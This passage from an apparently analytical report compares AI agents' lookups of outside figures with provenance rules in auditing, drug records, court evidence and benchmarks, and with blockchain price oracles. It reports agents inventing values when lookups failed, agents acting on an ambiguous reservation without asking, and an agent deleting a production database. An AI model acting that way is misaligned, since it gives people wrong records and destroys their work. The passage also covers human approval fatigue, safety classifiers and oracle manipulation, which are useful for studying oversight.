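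Of the three rates for that invoice, the transaction-date rate is the default, and the monthly average is a shortcut allowed only when exchange rates don't fluctuate significantly. IAS 21 doesn't give a percentage at which fluctuation becomes significant, so an agent can't look up the limit and someone at the company has to set it.

IAS 21 also doesn't name a publisher. When several rates are available for a currency, the company uses the one at which it could have settled the cash flows. This matters in countries with an official rate at which hardly anyone can buy dollars. Under an amendment that took effect in January 2025, a company that can't exchange a currency must estimate the rate at which an orderly exchange would take place, and disclose how it did so. An agent that booked the central bank's official rate could therefore be wrong even though the source was genuine, current and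 governmental.

Prices of investments raise a further problem, because vendors sell both observed prices and calculated ones. IFRS 13, the standard on fair value, ranks the inputs to a valuation in three levels:

| Level | Type of input | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An unadjusted quoted price for an identical item in an active market | The closing price of a listed share |
| 2 | Another observable input | The yield on a similar company's bonds |
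| 3 | An unobservable input | The company's own forecast of a start-up's sales |

The level depends on how a price was produced, not on the vendor's reputation. One data service might pass on a share price from a stock exchange, which is level 1, and also sell a model's estimate for a bond that nobody has traded for a month. Under IFRS 13, a company can use prices from vendors and brokers if it has determined that they developed the prices in line with the standard. It should also give more weight to a binding offer than to an indicative quote. An agent needs the type of each price as well as the number, but a data feed may not include the type.

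Accountants give the whole valuation the level of its lowest-level significant input. Xu and colleagues proposed a similar weakest-support rule for agents, but the accounting rule ignores minor inputs, which seems a useful refinement. A company could apply the accounting rule to a case file so that one trivial detail from a forum doesn't delay the rest.

Some vendor prices come from the vendor's own customers. The UK regulator of banks and insurers, the PRA, calls these "client-supplied" prices and warned in 2016 that investment managers could use them to manipulate their reported performance. It expects firms to limit such prices and to know clearly where all their prices come from. An agent that sees only the vendor's name would treat a client-supplied price as outside evidence, even though it came from the investment manager whose performance it is used to measure.

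### Drug records

Drug manufacturers have to convince inspectors that nobody invented or secretly changed their data. In the US, 21 CFR Part 11, a 1997 regulation, sets the conditions under which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper ones. Manufacturers must validate their systems and limit access to authorised people. They must also keep a computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail that records every creation, change and deletion without hiding earlier values. Where appropriate, the system must check that the source of data input is valid. A signed record must show the signer's name, the time of signing and what the signature means, such as review or approval.

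The FDA's Part 11 requires each signature to belong to one individual, so an agent can't sign with the credentials of the person it works for. The FDA said in 2003 that it would not normally enforce some of Part 11's requirements, including those on audit trails, but manufacturers must still meet the underlying record-keeping rules.

Inspectors often use the acronym ALCOA to summarise what they want data to be: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. Suppose an agent copies the permitted level of an impurity, 0.5%, from an official book of drug standards into a test record. The record is attributable if it identifies both the agent and the person responsible for it, and contemporaneous if the software logged the entry when it was made. The original is the published page or a true copy of it, so the agent's summary doesn't qualify.

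ALCOA works less well for outside figures than for laboratory readings. A faithful record of a reading stays correct because the reading belongs to one moment. A permitted level taken from a reference book may change in the next edition, and a record based on the old edition could still be attributable, legible, contemporaneous and a perfect copy of the original. A reviewer would find the error only under "accurate", and only by comparing the figure with the edition in force. A company that applies ALCOA to outside figures should therefore also record the edition and the dates when it applies.

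The European Union is rewriting its equivalent rules, and AI has become one of the main points of dispute. Annex 11 of its manufacturing guide covers computerised systems. When someone enters critical data by hand, the current version, from 2011, calls for an additional check by a second operator or by validated electronic means. The draft revision of July 2025 would expand the annex from five pages to 19, according to Bioprocess Online (2025).

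A new Annex 22 would cover AI. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the draft ruled out generative AI and language models for critical uses in manufacturing. That would presumably stop an agent from writing the impurity limit into a record used to decide whether a batch goes on sale. Many respondents wanted rules based on the risk of each use instead of a ban. The European Medicines Agency began reassessing the ban and scheduled a workshop on it for 30 June and 1 July 2026. Neither annex was final in August, according to IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), although the agency planned to have the new Annex 11 ready by the last quarter of the year.

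### Business records in court

US courts start from the opposite presumption to a reader of a ledger. They generally exclude hearsay, a statement that someone made outside the courtroom and that a party now offers as proof of what it asserts. A ledger entry is normally hearsay, but Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for business records. The record must meet these conditions:

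- Someone with knowledge made it, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event.
- The business kept it in the course of a regular activity, and making such records was its regular practice.
- A records custodian or another qualified witness confirms this, in person or by certificate.

The other side can still keep the record out by showing that the source of the information, or the way the business prepared the record, indicates a lack of trustworthiness.

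Outside information is a weak point in official records. In *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930), New York's highest court excluded a police officer's report of a fatal collision because it repeated what bystanders had said. The officer had a duty to report accurately, but the bystanders had no duty to give the officer accurate information. Under this reasoning, everyone who supplies or passes on the information must be acting in the regular course of business. An outsider's statement gains no authority from being put into an official form, a point similar to the one Romanchuk and Bondar make about tools.

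Some federal courts relax this requirement when one business adopts another's records. In *Air Land Forwarders v. United States* (1999), an appeals court let the government use outside shops' repair estimates for service members' belongings that were damaged in a move. The court accepted the estimates because the military relied on them in its own work and service members risked punishment for false claims. A company that books an agent's exchange rates also relies on them, but it would need a further reason to trust them, such as regular checks and a policy on sources.

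Published prices and rates are easier to admit as evidence. Rule 803(17) admits market quotations, lists and similar compilations that the public, or people in a particular occupation, generally rely on. To prove the euro's value on a given day, a company would do better to produce the published table than its own ledger, so it has good reason to save the table.

Facts that seem official can also fail to meet the rules of evidence. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) notes that in some recent federal prosecutions for crimes in Indian country, the government tried to prove that someone was Indian through the business records exception but didn't meet the exception's requirements.

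Output that a machine generates without human input generally isn't hearsay, because hearsay requires a statement by a person. The party offering it must instead show that it is authentic, for example with evidence that the system produces accurate results. In an agent's log, the time of retrieval is machine output, but the 1.10 on the page may be a person's statement, and copying it doesn't change that.

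A proposed Rule 707 would go further for machine output that resembles an expert's opinion. Stone explains that if no expert testified, the party offering the output would have to show that it rests on sufficient facts or data and comes from reliable methods, reliably applied. An agent's conclusion that a supplier is "financially sound" might well count as an opinion, though a copied exchange rate is probably too simple.

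The advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposed rule, with the Justice Department dissenting, and took comments until February 2026, according to Proskauer. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance it, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says any version is more than three years from taking effect. The American Bar Association calls the rule redundant because existing rules on experts handle complex computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The committee planned a small conference on the draft for the autumn.

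### LIBOR

A figure can come from a famous publisher, be accepted almost everywhere, and still be false. The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another. By 2012 it helped set payments on contracts with a face value of at least $300 trillion, from company loans to mortgages, and most of these contracts took the published number as given.

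The number came from estimates. Each working day, a panel of banks stated the rate at which each thought it could borrow, whether or not it had borrowed anything. The calculation dropped roughly the highest and lowest quarters and averaged the rest. This looks like good protection against a false submission, but it was only partial. Take an invented panel of eight:

| | Submissions (%) | Average of the middle four |
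|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.00, 2.01, 2.02, 2.03, 2.04, 2.05, 2.06, 2.07 | 2.035% |
| One bank changes 2.05 to 1.95 | 1.95, 2.00, 2.01, 2.02, 2.03, 2.04, 2.06, 2.07 | 2.025% |

The calculation discards the false 1.95, but the published rate still falls by 0.01 percentage points, because every low submission moves up one place and 2.01 enters the middle group. On a $1 billion loan, that saves the borrower $100,000 a year. Colluding banks could move the rate further.

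Banks had two reasons to misreport. Their traders held contracts whose value changed with small moves in LIBOR, and during the financial crisis a high submission could make a bank look weak. Barclays agreed in June 2012 to pay about $450 million to US and UK authorities over its submissions for LIBOR and its euro equivalent, and other banks paid more.

LIBOR would have looked more reliable on an auditor's checklist than it was. The publisher was well known, the market accepted the rate for exactly this purpose, and the panel banks knew more about bank borrowing than anyone else. But those banks also had a financial stake in the rate. An agent that accurately copied LIBOR from the official page would still have recorded a manipulated rate, and comparing several data vendors wouldn't have helped, since they all relayed the same number.

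In July 2013 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) published principles for benchmarks, covering governance, data quality, method and accountability. IOSCO later reviewed how the administrator of the WM/Reuters 4 p.m. London rate, a major exchange-rate benchmark, had applied them. The EU made similar requirements law in its Benchmarks Regulation, which mostly applied from January 2018. Administrators must manage conflicts of interest, use data that represents the market accurately, prefer real transactions where available and appropriate, publish their method, and keep records of the input data and any judgement they applied. Since January 2026 a narrower version of the regulation has applied mainly to the most important benchmarks.

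The regulation also requires banks and other supervised firms that use a benchmark to have a written plan for what they will do if it changes materially or disappears, with an alternative where feasible. This plan serves the same purpose as the fallback entry in a source register. Firms that used LIBOR needed such a fallback, because its last panel ended in June 2023 and its final temporary versions ended in September 2024.

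These protections don't cover every figure an agent might fetch. The EU regulation exempts central banks. It applies to benchmarks used in financial contracts and investment funds, but not to rates that a company uses only to book invoices.

### Whether an agent's lookup passes the same tests

The institutions have different aims, but their rules share several tests, which an agent's lookup meets to very different degrees:

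| Test | Example from the rules | Does an agent's lookup meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Named source | Auditors must learn where electronic information came from | Yes, if ordinary software saves the address and the response |
| Competence | Audit evidence should come from a knowledgeable source | Only if someone has judged the publisher for this kind of figure |
| Independence | Benchmark administrators must manage conflicts of interest | Usually unknown, since pages rarely disclose where they got a figure |
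| Timeliness | A business record must date from near the event | Yes for the time of entry, but the value may belong to another day |
| Responsible person | A Part 11 signature belongs to one individual | No, unless a person accepts responsibility |

Auditors mainly look for sources that are independent of the company, which client-supplied prices are not. Sources can also be independent of one another. If an agent uses five currency websites that all copy the European Central Bank's rates, its sources are independent of the company but not of one another.

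Agents are strongest on timeliness in the archival sense, because software can record the time of a lookup to the second, whereas a busy clerk may fill in the form days later. But the time stamp shows only when the agent looked up the value, while the rules on exchange rates and drug standards both require a value that applied on a particular date.

The last test is the one that better models won't meet by themselves, because all four institutions look for a responsible person: management answers for the accounts, a named employee signs the drug record, and someone vouches for the business record by testimony or certificate. That person need not have looked up the figure. In a court case, the records custodian usually didn't, and testifies about the company's regular practice. This suggests that a company could make someone responsible for the source and the procedure instead of every lookup,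 with approval of individual entries where the stakes justify it.

### The EU AI Act's logging duty

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

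This duty has not started. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, which Cooley dates to 24 July, postponed it. For stand-alone systems in listed fields, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, the National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry.

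An agent that books supplier invoices is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that assesses whether a person qualifies for a loan or a public benefit probably does. Such an agent might well look up an income threshold, yet Article 12 doesn't expressly require the log to show which page the threshold came from. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where the log must include the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. A public authority that wanted similar records for its benefit thresholds would have to add them to its own requirements. It would probably also need to keep the log for longer than six months, since a claimant may dispute a decision years later.

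## What blockchain price feeds show about automatic entries

Auditors, drug inspectors and courts all look for a person who answers for a figure. On blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep jointly, software has been writing outside prices into a binding record for years without anyone approving each one. Blockchains can hold smart contracts, programs that move money automatically when certain conditions are met. Some of them make loans and use outside prices to decide how much someone can borrow and when to sell the collateral. The services that supply these prices are called oracles or price feeds. In 2022, 41 attacks that manipulated oracles cost such programs over $400 million, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026).

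### The oracle problem

Thousands of computers run the Ethereum blockchain. Each repeats every calculation, and they all have to get the same result. They can check whether an account holds enough money, because the ledger contains the answer. But they can't each look up the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, on a website, because the price might change between one lookup and the next. If one computer got 3 and another got 7 (an example from ethereum.org's guide *Oracles*), they could no longer agree on what the ledger should contain.

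An oracle avoids this by writing the price into the ledger once, so that every computer reads the same number. The computers can confirm that the oracle wrote $2,000, but not that ether costs $2,000, which is known as the oracle problem. Signed data can prove which source a price came from, but the source can still manipulate the price, as *Stablecoins 2.0* (2020) points out. A company has a similar problem when its agent writes an exchange rate into its own ledger, because every report based on that ledger will show the same rate, whether or not it is right.

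### How a feed updates its price

Chainlink, a major supplier of price feeds, describes the process in Chainlink's *Decentralized Data Model*. For a token with a stored price of $100, it works roughly like this:

1. Several reporters, each run by a separate operator, watch the market through one or more data providers.
2. An update starts when a reporter finds that the market price differs from the stored price by more than a set amount. If that amount is 0.5%, a rise to $100.40 changes nothing, but a rise to $100.60 starts an update.
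3. If the price hardly moves, an update starts anyway after a fixed time, such as an hour.
4. The reporters submit their prices. If too few respond, the old price stays in place.
5. A smart contract combines the prices, typically by taking the median, and stores the result for other programs to read.

Price feeds skip small price changes because every write to the blockchain costs money, according to Chainlink's *What Is a Deviation Threshold?*. The stored price can therefore be off by about 0.5% even when the feed is working correctly. A lender with a safety margin can tolerate this error, but a company that must use an exact published rate in its tax return can't.

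If too few reporters respond, a program that reads the feed still gets a price, which may be hours old. Like an agent, the program therefore needs its own limit on how old the data can be.

### What a median can withstand

Suppose five reporters watch a token that trades at about $100, and some of them falsely report $150:

| False reports | Prices in order ($) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
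| 0 | 99.80, 99.90, 100.00, 100.10, 100.20 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 1 | 99.80, 99.90, 100.00, 100.10, 150.00 | 109.96 | 100.00 |
| 2 | 99.80, 99.90, 100.00, 150.00, 150.00 | 119.94 | 100.00 |
| 3 | 99.80, 99.90, 150.00, 150.00, 150.00 | 129.94 | 150.00 |

One false report raises the mean by almost $10 and leaves the median unchanged. With five reports, the median is the third in order. It can be higher than every honest price only if the third, fourth and fifth reports are all false, and the same reasoning applies to the low end. So as long as fewer than half the reports are false, the median stays within the range of the honest ones, though false reports can still move it within that range. If the two false reporters had replaced the two lowest prices instead of the two highest, the median would have been $100.20.

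This protection depends on the reporters making errors independently. If three of the five take their price from the same website, one mistake there produces three false reports. The ethereum.org guide warns that reporters who share a source are no safer than a single reporter. Some feeds fine reporters whose prices are far from the majority's, but the guide notes that these fines can't stop reporters from copying one another. The fines may even encourage copying, since a reporter who copies the majority is never fined.

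In November 2025, a Chainlink feed valued a token called wrsETH at about 1.65 million ether, although it was worth roughly one. Within 30 seconds, an attacker began using the overvalued token to borrow from Moonwell, a lending program, which was left with $3.7 million of loans that nobody would repay, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*. An anonymous thread reposted by OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, says that only a minority of the reporters gave the correct price. The thread suggests, but could not confirm, that the others relied on markets that had lost most of their money after an attack elsewhere. If the thread is right, the median was calculated as designed but was wrong because most of the reported prices were wrong.

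### Time-averaged prices

A median compares reports made at the same moment, so it can't help when someone briefly pushes up the market price itself. Some feeds therefore average the price over time:

average price = sum of (each price × minutes at that price) / total minutes

If a token trades at $100 for 29 minutes and an attacker pushes it to $500 for one minute, the 30-minute average is (29 × 100 + 1 × 500) / 30, or about $113. To raise the average to $500, the attacker has to hold the price there for the full half hour while other traders sell at the inflated price.

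The drawback is that real price changes also take time to appear in the average. If the token suddenly falls from $100 to $50 and stays there, the average is still about $83 after ten minutes and reaches $50 only after 30. Until then, the lender makes loans against collateral that it values above the market price. The ethereum.org guide describes a different kind of delay in the lending program Maker, which takes the median at once but waits for a set period before using it. This gives people a chance to notice an error.

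A company can usually wait half an hour for an exchange rate before recording it in its ledger. But averaging can also change what the figure means, as with the monthly average for the Lyon invoice.

### Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a trading platform run by smart contracts, where people could borrow tokens against the value of their accounts. In October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg used two accounts to take both sides of a large bet on the price of MNGO, the platform's own thinly traded token. He then bought MNGO on the exchanges that supplied the platform's price. The price rose more than tenfold within an hour, which made the winning account appear extremely valuable, and he borrowed about $110 million in other tokens against it. He later returned about $67 million.

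The feed had accurately reported what people were paying for MNGO. Chainlink's *Market Manipulation vs. Oracle Exploits* uses an invented token to separate this from a faulty feed:

| | Price without interference | Market price | Price in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated market | $100 | $200 | $200 |
| Faulty feed | $100 | $100 | $70 |

Chainlink sells feeds, so it has an interest in blaming the market for losses of the first kind. The distinction is still useful, because the two problems need different solutions. More reporters can correct a faulty feed, but in a manipulated market they will all accurately report $200. Averaging the price over a longer period would have helped at Mango. If a price rises tenfold for 40 minutes and then falls back, a 24-hour average rises by only 25%. The platform could also have limited how much anyone could borrow against a token that was so cheap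 to manipulate.

A jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud in April 2024, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the two commodities convictions and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). The judge found that no essential part of the conduct had taken place in New York, where prosecutors had brought the case, according to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025). The wire fraud charge also failed because the evidence didn't show that Eisenberg had made a false representation to Mango.

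The ruling didn't make this kind of manipulation legal. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the court judged the trades on outside exchanges by their effect on the broader market, regardless of what Mango's software allowed. The judge let prosecutors decide whether to retry the two vacated charges.

Similar attacks still work. In August 2026, an attacker spent $7 million pushing up the price of a token called MAMO, then used it as collateral to take almost $9 million from Moonwell (Harrison, 2026, *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year*). The attacker lost an estimated $3.8 million selling the MAMO afterwards but still made a profit. All the MAMO in circulation had been worth only about $6 million before the attack, according to The Defiant, a news site. Moonwell capped MAMO collateral,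 but the security firm QuillAudits found that the cap didn't cover tokens sent directly to the contract.

### Moonwell's missing multiplication

Moonwell's loss in February 2026 had a simpler cause. The program accepted cbETH, a token that represents ether plus accumulated rewards, as collateral. To value it in dollars, the software needed two numbers:

dollars per cbETH = ether per cbETH × dollars per ether ≈ 1.12 × 1,960 ≈ 2,200

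On 15 February, Moonwell switched to a new configuration that left out the dollar price of ether, so the software treated cbETH's correct price of 1.12 ether as $1.12. Taking the median of several reporters' figures would not have caught the error, because the figures could all have been correct, and a time average would not have caught it because the error persisted.

At that price, most loans backed by cbETH seemed to have almost no collateral. The rules let anyone repay part of such a loan and take collateral in return, so automated traders could pay about a dollar for a token worth $2,200. They took 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million. Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, puts the resulting bad debt at $1.78 million. Bad debt is what borrowers still owed after losing their collateral, so it doesn't measure their own losses. DL News puts users' losses at nearly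 $2.7 million.

Moonwell's risk manager noticed the false price within four minutes and stopped almost all new borrowing of cbETH, according to Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous account of the incident. But correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days, and traders kept seizing collateral in the meantime.

The evidence that AI caused the $1.78M loss at the DeFi protocol Moonwell is weaker than many reports suggest. For example, the summary in OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, states that Claude Opus 4.6 "co-authored faulty code for a price oracle". The code change did carry a tag naming Claude as co-author, but *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's coding tool adds this tag by default. The paper also notes that Moonwell's post-mortem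 attributed the loss to a configuration error, not to AI-written code. Rekt concludes that the AI made the error, but its list of Claude's contributions doesn't include the price formula.

Claude helped with the change that contained the error, but nobody has shown that it wrote the faulty part. An AI code reviewer and human reviewers also missed the mistake, as did an outside audit, according to a Moonwell engineer. The OECD summary is labelled as AI-generated, and its page carries a warning not to treat it as the organisation's official view. Someone who copied only the sentence about Claude into another register would leave out both the label and the warning.

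### Which lessons apply to agents

The developer Mikko Ohtamaa pointed out that Moonwell's tests never checked whether the price was plausible. A rule that blocked any price more than 20% away from the last one would have stopped a fall from $2,200 to $1.12. Agents that write exchange rates could use the same rule, which would also catch a rate quoted in the wrong direction if the error changed it by more than 20%. Entering the euro at 0.909 instead of 1.10 changes the rate by only about 17%, so the company would need a tighter limit or a check on the unit.

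Limits like this need maintenance too. In March 2026, a wrongly configured price cap at Aave, another lending program, valued a token about 2.85% too low and triggered about $26 million of forced sales (Miller, 2026, *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations*). It would be safer for a company's software to hold an entry with an unusual rate than to replace the rate with another number.

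When too few reporters respond, a feed writes nothing new. Agents could also do this when a lookup fails. In the tests described earlier, they sometimes invented a value instead, which a feed can't do because its software has no step that produces a price without reports.

The median is harder to transfer. It works when several reporters can observe the same quantity, which isn't the case for many facts that agents look up. The three exchange rates for the Lyon invoice were 1.08, 1.10 and 1.12. Their median is the transaction-date rate only by luck, because the three rates measure different things. A tax rate depends on a single statute, and definitions have no middle value.

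Many facts also have too few sources for a vote. Thousands of users may share the cost of a price feed for ether, but nobody would pay 20 reporters to watch one supplier's price list. A company could have five agents look up the price, but they would all read the same list. If they searched the web, they might all find the same page with a planted false price.

Prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections, are an intermediate case. Their smart contracts need answers to questions that a price feed can't settle, and developers have begun to use AI agents to answer them. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* argues for combining the agents with human oversight instead of relying on either alone.

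Blockchain errors also surface unusually fast because strangers can profit from them. Automated traders began exploiting Moonwell's false price almost immediately. Hardly anyone outside a company would gain from finding a wrong exchange rate on one of its invoices, so the error could remain in the ledger until an auditor happened to test that entry.

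## When a lookup or an entry should need approval

Few people outside a company would notice a wrong exchange rate in its ledger, so the company may want an employee to check the rate first. An approval gate is a point at which an agent must wait for an authorised person before it goes on. A company can put one in three places:

| Decision | What the approver can see | What approval costs |
|---|---|---|
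| The lookup | The query, the site or tool, and any price or terms, but no answer yet | An interruption for each search, most of them harmless |
| The source | The publisher, the type of rate and the date rule, but no particular invoice | An hour or two per field, and a periodic review |
| The entry | The figure, its source and the record it will change | A few minutes for each entry |

Approving a lookup doesn't approve entering its result in the record. An accountant who let the agent search for a rate for the Lyon invoice hasn't agreed to the monthly average of 1.08 that it found. Requiring approval for the entry too might not prevent a mistake, because the cited page does give 1.08 and the accountant would have no reason to object unless the screen also showed the company's policy.

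### When a review pays for itself

Reviewing an entry is worth the money when:

p × d × L > c

A review is worth its cost when p × d × L > c, where p is the probability that the entry is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong entry, L is the loss that catching it would prevent, and c is the cost of the review. Suppose 2% of entries are wrong, the reviewer catches 70% of those, and each review costs $3. A review is then worthwhile when the loss is above 3 / (0.02 × 0.70), or about $214. If an error would cost $1,000, a $3 review prevents $14 of loss on average.

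The loss can be very different from the size of the error. Booking the Lyon invoice at 1.08 instead of 1.10 understates the cost of the goods by $5,000 but doesn't change what the company pays. The loss might be an hour of an accountant's time, or far more if the error hides a breach of a loan agreement.

The error probability, p, should count only the errors that remain after software has checked the date, unit and other details. If those checks remove three-quarters of the errors, p falls to 0.5% and the threshold rises to $857. Reviewers can also introduce errors. If they wrongly change 1% of correct entries, at a cost of $100 each, a review effectively costs about $4 and the original threshold rises to $284.

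### Approval fatigue

The 70% catch rate may be much too high. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its users for approval many times in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93% of the requests, which Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* treats as evidence that human review wasn't working as a safety control. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the acceptance rate at 97%.

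An approval rate alone is weak evidence of how well a reviewer judges requests. If 3% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of all requests, and so does someone who rejects 3% at random. Anthropic accepts that most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands.

A test with known dangerous commands is more informative. Hyrax, a software blog, reports from Anthropic's figures that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. With the error rate and review cost from the invented example, those catch rates would move the threshold a long way:

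| Reviewer | Errors caught | Review pays above |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 70% | $214 |
| Testers early in a session | about 17% | $882 |
| Testers overall | 13.6% | $1,103 |
| Testers after 50 or more requests | about 5% | $3,000 |

An accountant comparing a rate with a row in a table has an easier job than someone judging an unfamiliar command, and would probably do better. A company can measure how well its reviewers do by adding known errors to the review queue and counting how many they catch.

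Fatigue also means that a company can't apply the rule to each entry separately. Take a day with 100 entries, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. An error would cost $5,000 in ten of them and $300 in the other 90. Every entry is above the $214 threshold, so the rule recommends reviewing them all. But suppose the reviewer catches 70% of errors when checking ten entries and only 20% when checking 100:

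| Entries reviewed | Expected loss prevented | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|
| The ten largest | $700 | $30 |
| All 100 | $308 | $300 |

The extra reviews cost $270 and make the result worse, because the reviewer misses more of the expensive errors.

One reply to the case against approval is that people do reject requests when the decision is substantial. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, and infers that developers read plans carefully but approve single requests by reflex. That's plausible, but people also reject plans because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who lets the agent run without approvals for all his coding, but goes back to checking each item when its work affects other teams, such as a review of a colleague's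 code.

Anthropic replaced most of the approval requests with a classifier, a model that screens actions before they run. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its performance didn't fall during long sessions. Anthropic benefits when customers let its agents work for longer, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason. However, the classifier screens for dangerous actions, and these figures don't show that it would detect a monthly average entered where the company wanted a daily rate. For that error, ordinary code that compares the entry with the company's chosen source is a better substitute for a tired reviewer than the classifier is.

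### What the rule leaves out

The approval rule treats errors in different entries as independent, but they often share a cause. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the agent has the wrong date rule, which would cost the company $50 on each of 1,000 invoices a year. Reviewing one invoice costs $3 and prevents only $0.70 of expected loss, so the approval rule would not require review of any of them. Reviewing the date rule once, with the same 70% chance of catching a mistake, prevents 0.02 × 0.70 × $50,000, or $700, of expected loss, which is more than two hours of the reviewer's time would cost.

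The average loss may also be the wrong measure. DAPLab, a Columbia University research group, argues that the benefits of agents build up gradually, while the harm they cause is sudden and can be enormous. One of its examples is an agent that deleted a company's production database. A wrong exchange rate will rarely do that much damage, but a low average loss doesn't protect a company from a single loss that could bankrupt it. The company should review any entry that could cause such a loss, even if the rule gives a low expected value, and limit what the agent can do so that safety doesn't depend on the reviewer.

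Legal duties apply even when a review costs more than it saves. If a regulation requires a named person to sign a drug record, for example, the company can't skip the signature. An auditor may also want evidence that the company controls how outside information enters its accounts, and a documented approval can supply it.

### The source register as approval in advance

A source register lets a company approve a source once per field instead of once per entry. This is a possible row for the Lyon invoice:

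| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Field | Exchange rate for booking supplier invoices in euros |
| Governing source | European Central Bank, daily reference rates |
| Value to use | Dollars per euro on the transaction date |
| Days without a rate | The latest earlier rate |
| Fallback | A named commercial supplier's middle rate for the same date |
| Permitted age | At most four days before the transaction date |
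| Hold for a person | Any rate more than 5% away from the last one booked |
| Excluded uses | Pricing currency deals; tax returns |
| Person responsible | Financial controller |
| Approval | Finance director, September 2026, version 12 |
| Next review | September 2027, or any change in accounting policy |

With this row in place, software would reject the 1.08 without asking anyone. The agent could book the transaction-date rate of 1.10 automatically, because the finance director has already decided it's the right kind of rate. The four-day limit allows for the Easter weekend. The row excludes tax returns because tax law may require a different date rule.

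The drawback is that a mistake in the register affects every entry that relies on it. That justifies having a second person check the row and testing it on a few old invoices before the agent uses it.

*From Prompts to Contracts* (Ahn and Kim, 2026) describes a similar system for an agent that answers questions about 25 listed Korean companies. Each source has a registered entry, called a manifest, that records its issuer, its location, the companies it covers and how the agent may use it. Before text from even an approved document can be used in an answer, the system must turn it into a claim about one company, linked to the original passage. Code then determines which claims the model may assert. The system also keeps summary pages for background, but these have no authority because summaries can omit facts.

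The researchers then tested whether instructions in a prompt could be as effective as rules in code. With instructions alone, some answers that reached the reader contained forbidden investment recommendations or internal system details. The rules in code blocked all of these, and all 120 runs still gave a useful answer. A separate safety filter also blocked them, but it refused so often that only 88 runs were useful. This supports enforcing a register in code, but it doesn't show how often a register prevents a wrong figure, because the test covered wording and leaks rather than the choice of source.

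### What should trigger a new decision

The register can't anticipate everything, so some events should send a figure to a person:

| Trigger | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| An unlisted source | Both listed sources are down, and the agent finds the rate on a bank's blog | The person responsible for the field |
| Conflicting values | The governing source gives 1.10, but the contract fixes the rate at 1.12 | The accountant who handles the supplier |
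| An old value | The latest rouble rate is from March 2022 | The person responsible for the field |
| A definition | The agent has to decide whether a contractor counts as an employee | Whoever may adopt definitions for the company |
| An irreversible entry | The figure goes into a payment or a filed tax return | The person authorised to pay or file |

The last column matters because the nearest available employee may not have the authority to decide. A clerk can confirm that the figure in a contract is 1.12, but shouldn't settle what "employee" means in the company's reports by clicking "approve". Not every conflict should require approval, because if any contradictory web page could hold up an entry, reviewers would soon have a queue of hundreds.

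An agent can only report a conflict that its tools reveal. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave agents requests like cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva when two reservations matched that name. They changed only what the search tool returned, and measured how often the agent went ahead without asking:

| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Three newest models |
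|---|---|---|
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |
| One reservation and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One reservation and a note that others may match | 79% | 3% to 14% |
| One reservation and no warning | 79% | 93% to 100% |

When the tool counted the second reservation, the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, always opened it and then stopped. Without a count or a warning, they acted almost as often as when only one reservation existed. More caution could not have helped, because the two situations looked the same to the agent. The same could happen with two suppliers that share a name.

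A prompt that limited agents to what the user's words authorised cut the 54% to 9%. It also made most agents much less willing to act when there was only one reservation, so a reviewer would get more pointless questions. Repairing the tool had a smaller downside. In a standard retail test with a second customer added who had the same name and postcode, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations when the lookup returned that customer first. A lookup that also checked the customer's street kept the task completion rate close to its level with one customer.

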